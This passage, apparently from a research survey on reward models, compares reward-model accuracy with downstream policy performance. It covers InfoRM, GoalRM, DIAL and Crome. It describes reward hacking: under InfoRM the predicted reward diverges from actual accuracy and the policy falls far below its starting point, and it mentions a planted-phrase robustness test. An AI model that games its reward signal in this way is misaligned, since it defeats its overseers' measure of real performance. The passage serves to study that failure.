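The most accurate reward model produced the best policy, and on familiar problem sets, ranking the reward models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the performance of their policies. But the size of the differences in accuracy was unrelated to the size of the differences in policy performance. On new problem sets, InfoRM was slightly more accurate than GoalRM, yet its policy was almost 39 points worse than GoalRM's and far below where it had started. The accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, including ones unlike any in that set. During training with InfoRM, the predicted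 reward diverged sharply from the policy's actual accuracy. InfoRM had also been among the more robust models in the test with the planted phrase, so resistance to one known cue did not protect the policy from other errors.

Only one small experiment has tested DIAL's effect on policies. Wu and Choudhury trained a policy to comply with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. After each round of PPO, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers, without new labels. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than one trained with a fixed reward model.

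Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome by best-of-$N$ selection, in which an unchanged language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. With $N = 4$, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%. With $N = 32$, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. The remaining cases were ties. Crome's advantage persisted when the reward model had more answers to choose from. But every answer still came from the original model, so the test is much less likely to expose the reward model's errors than reinforcement learning, which can make answers common that the original model would almost never write.
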